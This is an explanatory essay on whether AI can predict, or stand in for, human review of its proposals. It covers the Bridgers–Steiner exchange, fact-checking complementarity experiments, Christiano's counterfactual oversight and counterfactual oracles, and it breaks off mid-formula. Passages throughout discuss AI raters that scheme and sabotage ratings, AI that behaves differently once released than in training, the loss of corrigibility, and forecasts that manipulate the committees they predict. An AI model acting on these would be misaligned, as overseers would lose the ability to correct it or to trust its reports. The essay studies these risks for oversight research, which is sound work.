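# Learning human values or predicting a human committee: can AI stand in for real human review?

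## The disagreement and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act on what people want and value. One persistent difficulty is that people provide no single clear standard, because they disagree with each other and with themselves. The same person may accept a principle in general but reject it in a particular case, or answer a question differently when someone rephrases it. An AI needs some way to handle these conflicts. Some researchers want to keep real people reviewing what the AI proposes and to help them judge better. Another suggestion is that the AI should predict what a reviewing committee would decide. A third is that it should learn an account of people's values that holds up even though people contradict themselves.

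### A rule for donor kidneys

Suppose a national transplant service asks an AI system for a new rule for allocating donor kidneys, which takes effect only if a committee of surgeons, patients, ethicists and members of the public approves it. The AI proposes giving more weight to the years of life a patient would gain from a transplant, and less to the time the patient has already waited. The same number of kidneys would yield more years of life, but older patients who have spent years on dialysis would move down the list. Some committee members find this change obviously right and others find it unjust. One member votes for the principle in the morning but balks that afternoon when a colleague describes a 68-year-old who has waited six years.

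The most familiar answer is a *real review*, in which a committee of actual people examines an AI's proposal and gives a verdict on it. To help them judge well, the members can have more time, better evidence, and an AI assistant that checks the estimates and lays out which patients gain and which lose. The member who changed her mind has a chance to find out why. But these reviews are slow, and a transplant service could hold only a few a year.

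Alternatively, the AI could replace the committee's meeting with a *predicted review*, in which it forecasts the verdict that people would give and treats the forecast as their feedback. The *predictor* is the model, or the part of a model, that makes the forecast. If the predictor forecasts a rejection because the draft does too little for patients who have waited a long time, the AI revises the draft and runs the forecast again. It could test thousands of drafts this way before the committee met.

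Under *value learning*, the AI infers what people value from their behavior, statements and judgments, and acts on that. It can treat both the member's morning vote and her afternoon doubt as evidence of what she cares about, without having to dismiss either as a mistake. Her *meta-preferences*, meaning her preferences about her own preferences, are evidence too, including how she would want someone to resolve a conflict between them. A committee vote, real or forecast, is also evidence, and the AI looks for the rule that best fits all of it.

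### Feedback, values and deliberation

Developers already train AI systems on human judgments. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. The second model is therefore a predictor of human judgment, but it predicts quick ratings by individuals rather than the decision a group would reach after discussion.

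The method depends on people judging the outputs accurately. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) states the usual worry that this feedback may become unreliable once models begin to surpass the people who supervise them. Researchers working on *amplified oversight*, often called scalable oversight, try to use AI to help people supervise systems whose work they could not check alone.

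Value learning starts from a different problem. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* argues that nobody has satisfactorily defined the human values such an AI is meant to learn, and that the standard concept of preference is inadequate. He proposes instead that values are mental representations that encode the brain's "value function", a reinforcement learning term for an estimate of how much reward to expect from a situation. A developer can check a weather forecast against the weather, but without an agreed definition of values, it is less clear what to check a claim about someone's values against.

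One candidate is what people say after deliberation, in which they hear evidence and each other's reasons and can revise their views before answering. A snap judgment is the answer a person gives at once, often by a rule of thumb. Many people would trust the kidney committee's verdict after two days of discussion more than a show of hands in the first five minutes. Preferring the considered answer is itself a position on what people value, and it was criticized in the exchange that compared the three answers.

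### The exchange between Bridgers and Steiner

The exchange began with a post of December 24, 2024, on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), by Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain, Rory Greig and Rohin Shah, drew on the work of a Google DeepMind team that studies how AI can assist human raters. Bridgers had come to AI safety from cognitive science, as she explained in a talk earlier that year, *Scalable Oversight* (2024).

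They mainly claimed that people and AI systems have complementary strengths, so combining them should in principle give a better signal than either alone. A human rater might work with an AI assistant that points out flaws in an answer. Or people and AI might rate separately, and a procedure would choose between their judgments in each case, for instance by how confident the AI is. In a later paper with the same title as the post, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) reported a gain from such a combination on a fact-checking task. Some of the researchers behind this agenda have since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial $11 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving.

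The dispute concerned a short passage on values by Bridgers and colleagues. They wrote that people will probably have to keep giving input because human values keep evolving, and that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about values. They allowed that AI systems might get quite good at predicting what aligned behavior should be in unfamiliar cases, but thought AI was unlikely to figure out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. The passage combines a claim about meaning (people are accurate about values by definition) with a forecast about what AI will be able to do.

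Charlie Steiner, who has a doctorate in condensed matter physics and writes independently about value learning, objected to both. He replied that definitional accuracy is a convenient assumption on easy problems but breaks down on hard ones. People answer differently in different contexts, and turning their answers into good choices can take quite sophisticated interpretation. People sometimes even disown an answer when asked about the answer itself.

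The kidney committee shows why he called this a paradox. Suppose a member approves the rule but tells a colleague that the AI should not rely on her approval, because a patient's story has swayed her. She would prefer the AI to follow a certain statistical procedure, which rejects the rule. If she is right about the rule, the AI should adopt it, but if she is right about how to settle the question, the AI should not, so she cannot be right about both.

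His other objection was that AI will become smart enough to predict human behavior in new contexts. Steiner thought this was good news because the problem would be almost solved if someone could find a philosophically satisfying way to reduce moral questions to empirical questions about what people would do in new situations. But he also thought it was bad news for *corrigibility*, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. One hope for corrigibility is that an AI that doesn't know what people want will consult them and accept their corrections, because their responses give it information. An AI that can already predict those responses would no longer have that reason to consult people or accept their corrections.

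Bridgers, replying for the authors, thought the two sides agreed more than they disagreed, and separated two senses of accuracy:

- *Empirical accuracy* is how well people report their values, and work out what those values imply, under particular conditions. Time pressure, incentives, expertise and the way researchers measure the response can all make people inaccurate in this sense.
- *Definitional accuracy* is the claim that something counts as a human value only if people actually hold it, and that an AI's action is aligned with human values only if people deem it desirable. If no human would endorse the action even under the best conditions, it is out of line with human values by definition.

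She conceded that "accuracy" was perhaps a misleading word for the second idea. She proposed instead that people are by definition the source of information about human values, even when that information is hard to get from them.

The distinction answers the paradox, since a person can be the source of her values and still report them badly. It helps less with the kidney case, because the definition excludes an action that nobody would endorse, and some committee members do endorse the new rule. The definition also refers to the best conditions for judgment, which no actual meeting fully provides, so the standard is already partly hypothetical. Bridgers concluded from the definition that people will have to give some input to confirm that an AI is aligned. That conclusion also requires the premise that there is no way to find out what people would endorse without asking them.

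In her reply, Bridgers also suggested that better input might include judgment from experts with diverse cultural backgrounds, negotiation, incentives for reflective thinking, and AI help in countering biases and finding common ground. Her example was a constitution, a written set of principles for an AI to follow. Carefully selected and trained people would deliberate over a series of questions. The AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how it would apply in different scenarios. The people would then review the draft, and their disagreements with it could reveal a value the AI had missed or an exception they had forgotten to mention. The AI could revise the draft or challenge criticisms that seemed inconsistent with what they had said before. However smart AI gets, she maintained, people ultimately need to judge whether such a constitution is aligned and reasonable.

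Steiner accepted that people are the source of information about human values but rejected most of the rest of her argument. He summed up her program as an effort to make inaccurate people more accurate, and called it "doomed" as a research priority. He argued that people are not that consistent, even in what most of us would consider a neutral setting. Some people may regard their snap judgments and heuristics as an important part of being human, in which case a process that trains these away is not a neutral improvement. He also doubted that a single scale of accuracy could account for how much people's conclusions change with the reading list or the framing of an argument. If two fair reading lists led the kidney committee to opposite verdicts, it is hard to see what would make one verdict more accurate than the other. He proposed that AI should learn "a notion of human values that's robust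 to our inconsistency and disagreement".

Steiner made a separate argument against the claim that people must stay in the loop. A committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, and an AI that is good at predicting physical systems can predict this one. He wrote the system as Committee(time, proposal). This *committee function* takes a time and a proposal and returns the verdict that a given group would reach on the proposal if it met at that time. Before an important decision, the AI could predict the verdict and treat the prediction as feedback. Steiner concluded that if the prediction is accurate, the people do not need to meet. Paul Christiano's older scheme of counterfactual oversight is similar, except that people still review a small random sample of the decisions.

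The argument challenges the premise that one has to ask people to know what they would endorse. It does not by itself provide the robust notion of values that Steiner wants, because if a reading list can sway the committee, a perfect forecast of the committee will reproduce that effect. His comments leave open how the predicted committee and the learned values fit together, and his wider theory of values is relevant to that question.

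Steiner also wrote, in parentheses, that human control located in the physical world is more exposed to manipulation than control built into "the logical structure of the AI's decision-making". People can lobby or mislead the members of a real kidney committee, and so can the AI whose proposal the committee is judging. He thinks a forecast inside the AI's own decision procedure is harder to influence in these ways.

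In her closing reply, Bridgers took seriously the possibility that AI predictions could become very good, and asked how anyone would know when they had. She said some form of human input would be needed to test whether the AI had learned a robust notion of values and predicted accurately, though this need not be the prompt-and-response rating used in current training. She agreed that further input could be more limited if the test went well, but expected some to continue because values change and systems drift.

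Bridgers also narrowed her claim, saying that it was more about training, evaluation and monitoring than about real-time decisions. In the kidney case, people would judge sample allocation rules while the model is still learning, test the finished system's proposals before any hospital relies on it, and continue such checks once it is in use. The real-time decision would be the committee's vote on this particular rule. Steiner's predicted committee works just before an important decision, so he and Bridgers were partly talking about different stages. The overlap is still large, because a constitution that people review once shapes every decision the AI makes under it.

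On manipulation, Bridgers was hesitant about what she called AI paternalism, where developers assume the AI knows best and ignore human disagreement. She allowed that it might be appropriate for safety in some settings. An AI that predicts human values perfectly could still deceive people or sabotage their work. If it could tell training from release, it might behave well in training and differently afterwards. She accepted that human control carries risks, as does handing all control to the AI.

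### What still divides them

By the end, the two sides agreed on a lot. Both hold that human values come from people, who often report them badly. Both take seriously that AI may come to predict human judgment very well. Steiner argues for dropping the meeting only if the predictions are accurate, and Bridgers accepts that demonstrated accuracy would reduce the need for human input. They still disagree on four questions.

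1. Does a committee have one verdict to predict? The kidney committee might approve the rule or reject it depending on what its members read and who speaks first. Even if the verdict is stable, it is a further question whether it settles what the right rule is.
2. What would show that the predictions are accurate? When the forecast replaces the meeting, there is no real verdict to compare it with, and the proposals that matter most may be unlike any that a real committee has judged.
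3. Is a real committee or a predicted one easier to manipulate, whether the pressure comes from outsiders or from the AI itself?
4. Does a correct prediction have the authority of a decision? Suppose the committee would indeed have approved the new rule. A patient who loses a place on the list because of it could still object that nobody ever did.

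## Keeping people in the review and improving their judgment

One can argue for real human review even if AI is the better judge overall. Jain and colleagues tested people against an AI fact-checker that was more accurate on average, and they still argue for keeping people involved. Each of their three reasons depends on a different assumption about how AI will develop.

The first reason is that AI systems have uneven abilities, so one that beats people in a field overall may still do worse on particular problems within it. A mixed team of people and AI may also be harder to fool. A model in training can learn to exploit the weaknesses of whatever rates its answers, and a trick that works on an AI rater may fail on a person. This reason weakens as AI raters improve on the problems where people still do better.

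The second reason is the claim Steiner disputed, that AI will have to keep consulting people as their values change and new situations arise. Suppose surgeons begin to transplant kidneys from gene-edited pigs, and the transplant service has to decide whether a patient who accepts one stays on the waiting list for a human kidney. None of the committee's earlier votes covers this, so on this view the AI would have to consult the committee. This reason could still hold even if AI became better than people at every factual task, but it fails if an AI can predict the committee's answer, as Steiner expects.

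The third is about trust, because an AI rater might learn to scheme and could then sabotage the rating, for instance by passing another system's harmful output. People can sabotage a process too, but institutions have long experience of deciding whom to trust and guarding against bad actors. As Bridgers told Steiner, this worry remains even if an AI predicts human values perfectly.

They add that automation tends to move human input to another stage. If AI raters replace human raters, developers still need human judgments to train and test the AI raters, and somebody has to write any constitution the AI raters follow.

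### Writing a constitution together

In the exchange, Bridgers described a procedure people could use to do that writing with AI help. For the transplant service, it might work as follows.

1. Committee members answer questions before they see any draft. Should waiting time count for its own sake? May a rule consider age?
2. The AI turns their answers into draft principles and shows what these would mean for sample patients, including the 68-year-old who has waited six years.
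3. The members criticize the draft. One of them may object that it gives no priority to people who once donated a kidney themselves.
4. The AI revises the draft, or points out that an objection conflicts with an earlier answer. The members then reconsider one or the other.

This procedure partly answers Steiner's complaint that people are inconsistent, because it is designed to reveal contradictions and let the members resolve them. It also gives the AI a lot of influence, since the AI writes the draft, picks the sample patients and decides which objections to challenge. The procedure would have to be tested to find out whether it improves the members' judgment or only moves it closer to the AI's. Bridgers offered it as an illustration and cited no trial of it. The experiments by Jain and colleagues tested AI help on a simpler task, checking facts.

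### The fact-checking experiments

Jain and colleagues released their paper in October 2025 and later revised it. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the reference label.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training for the task. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. The AI's final verdict was the one most of these runs gave, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave it. If 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the final verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

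In the first round, 475 people recruited online rated the same sentences without AI help. Individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of the five or six ratings per sentence raised this to 80.6%, well below the AI's 87.7%.

The researchers then combined the two by *confidence-based routing*, keeping the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and using the human majority everywhere else. The combination reached 89.3%, better than either alone.

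The whole gain comes from 280 sentences, about 15% of the set, on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI got 60.5% of these right, or about 169, while the human majority got 71.3% right, or about 200. Replacing the AI's verdicts with the human ones adds about 30 correct answers out of 1,918, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. This works only if the AI is often wrong when its confidence is low and people do better on those same sentences.

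The AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to reviewers. It made the other 125 or so with higher confidence, and under this scheme nobody reviews them. Even perfect reviewers would therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they report the result, which probably makes the result look a little better than it should. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, however.

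### Why showing the AI's verdict did not help

Jain and colleagues then tested whether an AI assistant could make people more accurate on these 280 sentences, even though the assistant was less accurate than the people were. They compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. Some groups saw only search results, with or without selected quotations. Others also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict, confidence, or some combination of these.

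| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other two figures) |

The last row shows *over-reliance*, where people do worse with the assistant than without it when the assistant is wrong. Seeing a verdict makes raters more likely to agree with it, whether or not it is correct. Routing makes this more harmful because it sends people the cases on which the AI is least reliable. The AI was wrong on 12% of all the sentences but on almost 40% of those people reviewed, so its mistakes largely cancelled out what raters gained from its correct verdicts.

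Raters who saw only the quotations did not over-rely on the AI. The AI may find the right web page but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the page can draw a better one. Neither on-screen warnings that the AI could be mistaken nor a bonus for accurate ratings prevented over-reliance. In another condition, raters saw the AI argue for both verdicts, a simple form of debate. They did not over-rely on it, but they were no more accurate than people without help, perhaps because they had twice as much text to read as in any other condition.

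The benefit of the quotations is less certain than the harm from the verdicts. The quotations produced the only significant improvement among nine comparisons, and that result (p = 0.023) would not be significant after a strict correction for their number. The researchers ran a follow-up with 264 people and more ratings per sentence. The majority vote of these assisted raters was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. But the researchers had opened this round to people from the earlier ones, so some raters had already practiced, while the 89.3% for unassisted raters came from the first round.

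A later round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Unassisted individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. I compare individual scores because the paper reports the first round's majority vote inconsistently, as 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix. Routing with these more practiced raters reached 90.3% without assistance and only slightly more, 90.5%, with quotations. On the low-confidence sentences, raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, scored 70.0%, below the 74.1% for raters with no help.

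A likely explanation is that practiced raters can find most of the useful evidence themselves, so the assistant's quotations add little, while its wrong verdicts can still mislead them. The gain from assistance did not hold up in the later round, though the gain from routing did. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" and conclude that developers will have to keep adapting the assistance as raters improve.

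### Whether the gain appears elsewhere

A gain of this kind is unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

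The average combines gains and losses, in a pattern that fits the fact-checking result. Combining people with AI produced a gain of 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. Routing partly avoids the need for that skill by giving people only the cases on which they are likely to be better, but it needs some other way to find those cases.

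Jain led two follow-up projects in 2026, and both found this hard to do on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on questions about facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and deception. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items these were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

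The deception result is relevant to the argument from trust. If an AI might sabotage the rating, its own confidence is a poor guide to which cases people should check. An AI that gave the same false verdict on every run would score as fully confident, so no reviewer would see its verdict. People would therefore also have to check some cases on which the AI is confident.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* covers 3,957 items and offers better support for the argument from ability. On 12.7% of all items, three-person committees without AI help were right and Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, was wrong. Someone who always knew which source to believe would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for the model alone. The errors of people and models also overlapped less than the errors of two models (a correlation of 0.41 against 0.60), so a person adds more independent information than a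 second AI does. But across 260 combinations of task, model and method, the routing methods scored an average of 0.3 points below the better single source.

As in the fact-checking experiments, people's errors were more like the AI's when they had its assistance. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with short reasons, their committees' accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers had shuffled the candidates and hidden the AI's confidence to discourage deference. They caution that this comparison does not show that the assistance caused the drop.

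Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, explain mathematically why shared errors matter so much. In their model, a person and an AI each estimate some true quantity, and the person does not know exactly how good the AI is. They ask when some way of using the AI's estimate is guaranteed to reduce the person's average squared error. The condition is

γ < δ × *n*

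where γ is the largest covariance (a measure of how far two quantities vary together) that the person thinks possible between her errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest she thinks possible between the AI's estimate and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is error. If δ is 0.4 and *n* is 0.25, γ has to be below 0.1. The better the person's own judgment, the smaller *n* is, and the less shared error she can tolerate. If the errors tend to go in opposite directions, γ is negative and any positive δ is enough. Byun and Wilder found that human and AI errors mostly went in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments.

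In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful reading of the older experiments. They reanalyzed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected and found that only 10 of the 74 told participants the correct answer after a case. Explanations were associated with a loss of 0.31 standard deviations without this feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it, although the uncertainty range for the gain included zero. People may need to see how often an assistant is right before they can use its explanations well. None of the studies had varied the feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues present this as a correlation that still needs a direct test.

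### From facts to values

All these results depend on knowing the right answer. In a 2024 talk, Bridgers said her team chose fact-checking partly because its ground truth is "arguably more objective" than judgments of preference or quality. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* uses only tasks with reliable reference answers. Its tasks closest to values are 800 items from a benchmark of emotional intelligence in conversation, and these also have an answer key. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that there may already be no good way to get reference labels for some questions, such as those about moral reasoning.

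Much of the method depends on labels and has no obvious equivalent without them. The researchers used labels to measure accuracy, choose the threshold, check that confidence tracked correctness, and tell helpful influence from over-reliance. Suppose the AI reports a confidence of 0.95 that the new kidney rule is fair. That figure means that its runs agree with each other, which they could do just as closely on a view that half the committee rejects. Routing by confidence would then skip the committee on a question its members would have wanted to debate.

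A majority vote also means something different here. When five people check a fact, it helps because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out. But if three committee members favor the kidney rule and two oppose it, the two are not necessarily mistaken. The members also cannot get the feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend, because nobody can tell them after each case which verdict was correct.

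Some of the findings probably carry over. Many disputes about values include disputes about facts, such as how many years of life a transplant adds at the age of 68. An assistant can help with these as it did in the experiments, by showing the committee the survival data without its own recommendation. Seeing the AI's verdict is also likely to sway value judgments, perhaps more strongly where nobody can look up the answer. Researchers could measure this effect without knowing the correct answers by randomly assigning committees to see opposite recommendations and comparing their votes. The comparison would show how much the AI sways people, but not whether it improves their judgment.

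For the constitution procedure, the evidence favors having members answer questions before they see a draft, as Bridgers proposed. It also suggests that it matters who writes the questions. Xu and colleagues had an AI divide each task into smaller questions, some of which people answered. On the deception tasks, the AI wrote questions about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, but not about whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. Dividing those tasks this way did not improve results. An AI that prepared the committee's questions could likewise write about survival rates and waiting times but leave out whether it is fair to move someone down the list after six years.

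Bridgers claims that people are by definition the source of their values, but we cannot use that definition to tell whether an AI assistant has improved a member's judgment or led her astray. If she opposes the rule before talking to the assistant and supports it afterwards, both verdicts are hers. The committee could tell her how the assistant presented the case and ask which verdict she stands by. That keeps the decision with her, but her answer may again depend on how someone words the question.

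## Replacing the review with a prediction of it

Routing and AI assistance are ways of improving a meeting that still takes place. Steiner argues that with a good enough AI, it would not have to. In numbered steps, his argument about the committee is this:

1. The committee is a physical system. (Empirical.)
2. A good enough AI can forecast its verdict. (Empirical.)
3. The forecast can replace the verdict as feedback. (Partly a claim about what review is for.)
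4. So if the forecast is accurate, the committee does not need to meet.

The fact that a committee is a physical system does not mean that an AI can predict its decisions. The atmosphere is a physical system too, and nobody can say whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular afternoon three months from now. Whether an AI can forecast a committee depends on how predictable committees are and how much the AI knows about the particular committee. It would not have to simulate anyone's brain. Someone who has sat on the kidney committee with the same surgeon for years can often guess her vote, and an AI might do it in a similar way.

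The claim about feedback is true in one trivial sense, since software can take a forecast as input wherever it would otherwise take a vote. But the conclusion requires that the verdict be all anyone wants from a review. If the transplant service holds the meeting only to find out whether the rule is acceptable, an accurate forecast gives it the same information sooner. If the meeting also gives the service the right to impose the rule on patients, a forecast may not be enough, and better evidence about forecasting would not settle whether it is.

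### Consulting people at random

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, had already proposed a more cautious version. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he starts from three familiar arrangements: a system runs without supervision, a person gives it every instruction, or a person watches and can overrule it. Counterfactual oversight is his fourth. Each time the AI needs feedback on a decision, it goes through these steps:

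1. It flips a biased coin that lands heads with a very small probability. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
2. If the coin lands heads, the AI gives people the relevant context and asks for their verdict, which they can deliver long afterwards. If it lands tails, the AI consults nobody.
3. Either way, the AI predicts what people would eventually say if the coin had landed heads.
4. It acts on this prediction as if people had actually said it.

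The scheme requires that the predictor cannot predict how the coin will land. Its task is then an ordinary conditional forecast of what these people will say if the coin lands heads. It has to forecast equally well in every case, because people might review any of them.

Suppose a national health service uses an AI for a million routine decisions a day, such as which patient to call in first for a scan. If the coin has a 0.001% chance of landing heads, it will send about ten decisions a day to a committee (1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10), and the number will be between 5 and 15 on roughly nine days in ten. If a committee of twelve spends two full days on each case, the service needs about 20 committees working at once, or 240 people. It would need 24 million people to review every decision this way.

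A small chance of real review works much less well for rare decisions. If the transplant service changes its allocation rule four times a year, a 0.001% chance gives one real review about every 25,000 years. The service could choose a higher probability for rule changes than for scan appointments, but the closer it gets to 100%, the less time it saves. Steiner's argument is about important decisions, which are often rare.

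A real review in this scheme also comes too late to stop the decision under review. The AI acts on its forecast even when the coin lands heads, so if the committee rejects the decision, its verdict can only improve later forecasts. This hardly matters for a scan appointment, but it matters a great deal to a patient who missed out on a kidney because the AI had already given it to someone else.

### More time, more people, and some real reviews

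Under counterfactual oversight, the AI can act within seconds on its forecast of what people would conclude after ten hours of discussion, whereas a live review would delay the decision by those ten hours. Christiano expects this to reduce human error, particularly in decisions that people would otherwise make quickly or under emotional pressure. The reviewers also need little advance training, because they can learn about a case when the AI asks them about it.

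The group can also be any size. Christiano's extreme example is "democracy-in-the-loop", in which the AI predicts how a whole electorate would vote. He concedes that there would be a few practical issues. A country couldn't hold ten referendums a day, but it might hold one a year. If the AI made a million decisions a day, each would then have about a one in 365 million chance of going to a vote, so the predictor would have to learn nearly everything about how the country votes from other sources.

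Christiano gives two reasons to keep the probability of a real review above zero. First, people consulted only once a century may forget what they are supposed to do. He thinks this is easy to avoid, since one person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines and carefully review only a few decisions a day. Second, the predictor needs examples to learn from. A capable AI may need very few, because it can draw on other things it knows about the reviewers. If it hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes", it can infer that this person would object to a plan that involves dropping them, even if it has never seen a box dropped. A weaker AI may have to consult people regularly, though many similar systems could share what it learns.

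### Two places to look when something goes wrong

Christiano claims that, with a strong predictor, the system fails only if the predictor was wrong about what people would say or human oversight would have failed too. Suppose the AI adopts a kidney rule that unfairly disadvantages patients with diabetes. If the committee would have noticed the problem, the predictor made a mistake; otherwise, a real meeting would have approved the same rule.

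Each source of failure is a separate research problem. Christiano named both in a grant summary that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023): the AI must not cause harm by predicting people wrongly, and people must be able to give meaningful oversight in areas too complex for them to reason about unaided. Work on helping reviewers is also useful here, because if some form of assistance makes real committees more accurate, the AI can predict the verdict of a committee that has it.

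Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed this division with Christiano in an online exchange. Christiano asked him to imagine an AI that is safe when it consults people, and a copy of it that mostly predicts their answers. He claimed that the copy will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original would have failed catastrophically too. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, "so long as nothing goes wrong", but some of the problems he thought possible are serious.

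People change as they review, so someone who has answered 99 questions may answer the hundredth differently from someone who has not seen them. Suppose a committee reviews successive drafts of a rule for allocating kidneys, each slightly harsher on older patients than the last. After 99 drafts, it might notice the trend and refuse to go further. A new committee shown only the hundredth draft would see just a small change from the current rule. If the AI predicts a new committee's verdict each time, it could predict every verdict correctly and still end up with a rule that a committee reviewing every draft would have stopped.

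Small omissions can also add up. Yudkowsky imagines an important remark that a person would make in at least one of every hundred rounds of instructions. A predictor that always gives the most likely answer would leave the remark out every time, because the person is unlikely to make it in any single round. If the chance is 1% in each round and the rounds are independent, a real person would have a 63% chance of making the remark at least once in a hundred rounds (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The predictor could instead draw its answers at random with the right probabilities. Christiano suggested in the same discussion that an AI could learn to recognize instructions to which people would have even a 1% chance of objecting strongly. That would catch more of the rare objections, but it would also stop the AI in many cases where nobody would have objected.

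Christiano had also made the stronger claim that if people behave sensibly, a catastrophe would require a prediction that is obviously and badly wrong. Yudkowsky asked to whom it would be obvious. In his illustration, a person can see into ten barrels, but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI then predicts "red" for the tenth, which is full of white balls. The prediction is reasonable given the AI's evidence, but absurd to the person looking into the barrel. Yudkowsky thought people should stay involved precisely because such a gap could arise in some critical new case.

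Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed mostly about how often to expect serious mistakes. Yudkowsky doubted that the AI systems we would want to build could predict people reliably at every one of the most critical moments. Christiano thought that avoiding the worst errors takes only a crude understanding of people, since it isn't hard to predict that people would refuse to give an instruction that gets them killed. That is plausible for instructions with plainly fatal results, but less reassuring for the kidney rule, where the AI has to predict how people would weigh one unfairness against another.

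### The resemblance to ordinary training

Christiano argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that counterfactual oversight is close to *supervised learning*, the standard way to train a model on examples with known answers. Developers usually collect examples, have people label them with the right answers, train the model and release it. The world may then change so much that the old examples no longer represent it. The model may also have learned a coincidental pattern. If most of the rules that past committees rejected came from one hospital, a predictor might learn to forecast rejection for anything in that hospital's format.

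The usual remedies are to keep collecting labels after release and to make the training examples as similar as possible to the cases the model will meet. Counterfactual oversight takes both as far as they can go. People keep labeling a random sample of real cases, each chosen after the model has made its decision. As long as the model cannot predict which cases will be chosen, the labeled cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest. Christiano concludes that a model that behaves well on the training data "really must behave well on test data".

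This partly answers Bridgers's worry that an AI might behave well in training and differently after release. Counterfactual oversight has no separate training period for the AI to recognize, and people might review any decision. But the guarantee covers typical cases, and a sample of ten decisions a day can miss a rare kind for years. The number of reviews needed depends on how rare and how harmful the errors are.

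Christiano thinks the full procedure would usually be overkill, and he doubts that researchers will ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training examples. He wanted to find out whether supervised learning must break down as AI becomes very powerful. He had expected human judgments to be useful only as extra information for an AI whose goals were defined some other way, but after considering counterfactual oversight, he thought they might help define correct behavior.

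### A committee that never meets

Steiner's version has no coin and no sample. Christiano had considered a similar approach, with an instruction such as "Predict what Bob would say, if we had trained him to oversee you." He wrote that this would not change the details much, but to be safe he assumed that the AI would need real reviews to predict well.

He may be right about the day-to-day operation if the predictor is very capable. The larger change is that, without the coin, the AI forecasts a meeting that will never happen, so no verdict can correct the forecast. With the coin, every meeting has some chance of taking place, and the few that do supply verdicts to compare with the forecasts. The AI may still have learned from past committees, but if it misjudges how people now feel about transplants from gene-edited pigs, nothing in the procedure will reveal the mistake.

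Somebody also has to describe the imaginary meeting. When the transplant service convenes a real committee, it has to decide who sits on it, what they read and how long they talk. These choices are just as necessary for a committee that never meets, but they are easier to leave vague, and the AI would fill in whatever the description omits. Somebody also has to decide whether the members may consult an AI. If they may, and they would consult the same AI that is forecasting their verdict, it has to forecast its own advice as well.

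### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also influence the event it describes. Suppose the transplant service tells the real committee, before the vote, what the AI expects it to decide. If enough undecided members follow the forecast, whichever decision the AI predicted would come true, though either prediction would fail if enough members resented it and voted the other way. With a compliant committee, rewarding the AI for accuracy gives it no reason to report what the members would have decided by themselves, since it can determine the outcome through its forecast.

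Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a remedy for this. An *oracle* is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. In a small, random share of cases, which they call *erasures*, nobody does read it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. In all other cases the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people see the answer. The reward is

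*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

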